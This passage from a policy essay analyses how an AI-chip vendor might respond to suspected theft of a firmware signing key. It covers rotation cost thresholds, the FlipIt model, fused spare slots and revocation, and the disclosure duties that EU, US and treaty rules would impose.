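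Investigating first is worthwhile when the result could change the decision. Suppose a chip has plenty of slots, and a 30-day investigation would uncover half of real thefts and never raise a false alarm. If the probability of theft is p = 10%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $40 million and immediate rotation costs $50 million. Investigating first has an expected cost of $24 million, because there is a 5% chance of finding a theft after 30 days of harm and then rotating, which costs $80 million, and a 5% chance of missing a theft, which costs $400 million.

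At p = 50%, the owner should rotate the key immediately. Even if an investigation found nothing, the probability would still be 33%, and the owner would rotate anyway. Waiting 30 days for the result would therefore only add $15 million of expected harm.

If covert rotation takes 90 days to protect the chips and open rotation takes 20, the 70 extra days have an expected cost of $21 million at p = 30%, based on the harm figure. Covert rotation is justified only if hiding the reason from the thief is worth at least that much.

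### FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeover

The rotation rule treats theft as a single event, but a thief who loses a key can come back for the next one. FlipIt models this as a repeated contest in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a signing key. Either can take control at any time, the attacker by stealing the key and the defender by replacing it, and each move has a fixed cost. Neither player sees the other's moves. A player can find out who has control only by moving, and the move is wasted if that player already had control.

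Each player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving:

benefit = γ − kα

Here γ is the share of time in control, α is the number of moves per day, and k is the cost of one move, measured in days of control. If a day of control is worth $1 million to the defender, a $50 million rotation has a k of 50.

In the periodic version of the game, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves every 100 days and the attacker every 400. The attacker then moves in a quarter of the defender's intervals, on average halfway through, and so controls the key for an eighth of the time.

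Van Dijk and colleagues find the equilibrium of this game, the pair of speeds at which neither player would gain by changing only their own. If the defender's cost, k<sub>D</sub>, is higher than the attacker's, k<sub>A</sub>, the two move at these rates:

α<sub>D</sub> = k<sub>A</sub> / (2k<sub>D</sub><sup>2</sup>)  
α<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (2k<sub>D</sub>)

If the attacker's cost is higher, the formulas swap. In either case, the player with the higher cost gets a benefit of zero, because moving costs exactly as much as the control it gains is worth. The other player's benefit is 1 minus the ratio of the lower cost to the higher, so both get zero if the costs are equal.

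The table applies these formulas to three illustrative cases. Costs and intervals are in days.

| Case | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Defender in control | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive rotation | 50 | 20 | 250 | 100 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Cheap rotation | 5 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |
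| Expensive rotation, harder theft | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

A chip vendor with few spare fused slots is worse off than in the expensive-rotation case, because it cannot change keys once the slots run out. A chip with three spare slots and a five-year life cannot change keys every 250 days, since that would take seven rotations. Each rotation also leaves one fewer slot for an emergency. If that adds $100 million to the cost of a rotation, as in the last-slot example, k rises from 50 to 150 and the defender's equilibrium interval becomes 2,250 days, which is longer than the chip will last.

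FlipIt exaggerates the danger by assuming that every attack succeeds, whereas a state might spend years trying to steal a root key and fail. But it also understates the danger by letting the defender take back full control with one move, whereas a real thief can keep using the old key on chips that never update.

The basic game also ignores the risk that a forged signature will give the thief away. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant for signing keys in which the defender sometimes discovers the theft by intercepting a forgery. This would help the defender only against a thief who shows forged signatures to other people.

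### Cheaper rotation and keys below the root

Van Dijk and colleagues also show that a defender who retakes control often enough can make the attacker give up. If a theft is worthwhile only when it gives the attacker more than 20 days of control on average, replacing the key at least every 40 days would leave a thief who cannot see the changes with nothing to gain. Bowers and colleagues add that a thief who learns of each change can steal the new key immediately, so the defender has to replace it at least every 20 days. A root key thief would usually learn of a change, because the new public key appears in the update.

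Replacing ordinary keys this quickly can be affordable. Bowers and colleagues imagine a company with 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. Replacing a key costs $1, an attack that steals all of them costs $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year. The attack therefore takes three months to pay for itself. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than every three months, at about $4 per key a year, a rational attacker gives up.

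A vendor could do this with working keys held below the root, but not with fuses. The root key would sign a certificate for a working key, and the working key would sign the firmware. If someone stole the working key, the vendor would use the root to certify a new one and tell the chips to reject certificates with older numbers, which would use no fused slot. The vendor could also keep the root offline for most of the year, giving a thief fewer chances to copy it.

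The chip's read-only code has to support such a scheme from the start. It should accept a new minimum certificate number only from the root key, so that a thief with a working key cannot lock the vendor out. Working keys do not protect against a thief who has the root key, or against an owner who refuses the message cancelling the old certificate.

The vendor could instead make theft harder. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a secret across several servers so that an attacker has to break into all of them. If that raised the attacker's cost from 20 days to 100, the vendor would move from the first row of the table to the last and keep half of the key's value. Petrie's idea of having several regulators sign each licence would have a similar effect, and if only two-thirds had to sign, they could keep signing licences after one lost its key.

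Splitting the key does not remove the need for spare slots. In the last row, the defender still rotates the key every 200 days, or nine times in five years. A chip with three spares could not support that many rotations, so the vendor would have to rely on the split to deter theft.

A vendor that rotates keys regularly should vary the timing. Bowers and colleagues criticise the common rule that employees change their passwords every 90 days, because an attacker who knows the schedule can steal each new password as soon as it takes effect. Irregular timing would also keep an extra rotation after a suspected theft from standing out.

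### Treating every suspicion as a leak

A simpler policy would be to respond to every serious suspicion as if the key were already online. Nobody would have to estimate a probability, and a vendor could not use uncertainty to excuse delay. RSA's customers, who waited 11 weeks for an offer of new tokens, would have been better off.

The policy works badly for fused keys. Suppose a vendor has three spare slots and seriously suspects theft ten times during the life of a chip, and one of those suspicions is correct. If the real theft is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is a 70% chance that false alarms will already have used all three spares. A rival could also use up the slots by staging break-ins that look like key thefts, which would be much easier than stealing a key.

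When a key is cheap to replace, the policy is close to the rotation rule. If replacing a working key costs $500,000 and would prevent the same $400 million of harm, the threshold is 0.125%, so almost any serious suspicion is enough to justify replacement. A vendor can also take reversible precautions without using up a slot, such as suspending signing or requiring more people to approve each release.

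### Whether revocation prevents permanent harm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, is more optimistic about stolen keys. An appendix says they do not create permanent vulnerabilities, because key revocation is already a common feature of cryptographic systems. The passage is about verifying an agreement when inspectors do not trust the chip's designer, who normally has the authority to sign firmware updates.

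The claim is true of verifiers, which can stop accepting a root certificate, and of working keys on chips that receive the cancellation. Whether it is true of a fused root key depends on the chip's design. *T-Edge* (2024), which proposes a security system for small remote computers, says that revoking a root of trust stored in fuses is infeasible if the designer left no spare space. If the secret is in battery-backed memory instead, the owner's provisioning service can erase it and write a new one, sometimes remotely.

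Battery-backed memory might suit future AI chips, but they would still need a key that nobody can replace. The chip would have to verify any order to change its root key, and anyone who stole the key that signs those orders could change the root key too.

Baker and colleagues are more careful in their table than in the sentence in the appendix. In the table, they recommend revocation "where applicable", and they note in a footnote that manufacturers often burn start-up code into a chip in a form that no update can change. They also suggest either not using vulnerable hardware or relying on other kinds of verification.

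For current chips, the answer may depend on details that vendors have not published. Petrie quotes an Nvidia document that lists key revocation among the H100's security features, but the quoted passage does not give the number of spare keys.

Spare keys help only if the chip's owner is willing to switch to them. In the agreements Baker and colleagues discuss, the state under inspection operates the chips. Inspectors could require that state to show that every declared chip now rejects the old key, and treat a refusal as a violation. This would be an advantage over chasing smugglers, but it would not cover undeclared chips. Revocation also cannot undo what the thief has already done, such as training a prohibited model or copying a company's unreleased one.

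### Who has to know

A vendor's customers, investors, regulators and allies may all have a claim to be told about a theft, but not always at the same time. The table lists current legal duties and, where no specific rule applies, what would be sensible.

| | After a public leak | After a suspected silent theft |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Immediately, with instructions | When the update is ready, or earlier if someone is attacking them |
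| Investors | Within days, if the loss is material | The same once the vendor finds a material incident, unless the government allows a delay |
| Regulators | Immediately | Immediately, but only a few named officials |
| Allies that rely on the chips' reports | Immediately | Before they make an important decision based on those reports |
| Treaty partners | Immediately | Before rotation, if the chips need their signatures |

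The European Union has the shortest deadline. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. After becoming aware of a problem, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

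The theft of a firmware signing key would probably count as a severe incident even if nobody had yet seen a forgery. It is less clear when a vendor that only suspects a theft has "become aware" of it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, but manufacturers need not search their old products for problems. That gives a vendor with a vague suspicion some reason not to investigate. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring vendors to report any suspicion strong enough to warrant an investigation.

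These reports go to officials rather than the public, which makes them easier to reconcile with a secret investigation. However, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that a collection of reports about unfixed flaws is a target for spies. The delegated act lets authorities delay passing reports on.

American securities rules conflict more directly with secrecy. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) notes that the company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" and that the filing becomes public immediately.

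The attorney general can postpone the filing if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations*, the Department of Justice (2023) describes delays of up to 30 days, another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a final 60. Any delay beyond 120 days would require an exemption from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The attorney general must approve the first delay within the original four business days, so the department advises companies to contact the FBI even before they have decided whether an incident is material.

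The department considers the danger of disclosing the incident rather than the danger of the incident itself. One ground it accepts is that the attackers used a method with no known remedy and that disclosure could lead to more incidents. This ground fits a software flaw better than a stolen fused key with no spare, because announcing a flaw can help others find it, while announcing the theft does not give anyone else the key. A vendor would have a stronger case if disclosure would undermine repairs to critical systems, expose a confidential source or spoil an operation against the thief.

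Intelligence agencies are most likely to raise the last two grounds, and they may be the first to learn of a silent theft. An agency with an informant inside the thief's organisation would want to protect that person and watch how the thief uses the key. At $1 million of harm a day, watching a confirmed theft for the full 120 days would cost $120 million, more than twice the cost of rotation. The vendor's customers would unknowingly bear much of that harm so that the agency could gather intelligence.

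A vendor can sometimes avoid the conflict by disclosing less. The SEC's rule does not require technical details that would impede the response, so the vendor could report a break-in at its signing facility without saying which key it suspects the intruders copied. Investors would learn that something serious had happened, but the thief would also learn that the vendor had detected the break-in.

According to LexBlog, five American banking and finance associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the public filing requirement, partly because it conflicts with confidential reporting to the authorities. For a root key, confidential reports would protect an investigation better, but they would also make it easier for a vendor and its government to hide a theft from foreign customers. The US attorney general's approval of a delay in the filing would not reassure a Chinese buyer who already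 suspected the US government of holding the key.

A treaty could make a secret response impossible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that accept new firmware only if all, or a large fraction, of the participating states have signed it. One stolen key would not be enough to install malicious firmware. But replacing that key through an update would require signatures from the other participants, and one of them might be the thief. If every participant had to sign, the thief could block the replacement by refusing. If only four of five had to sign, the other four could go ahead, though the thief would probably find out.
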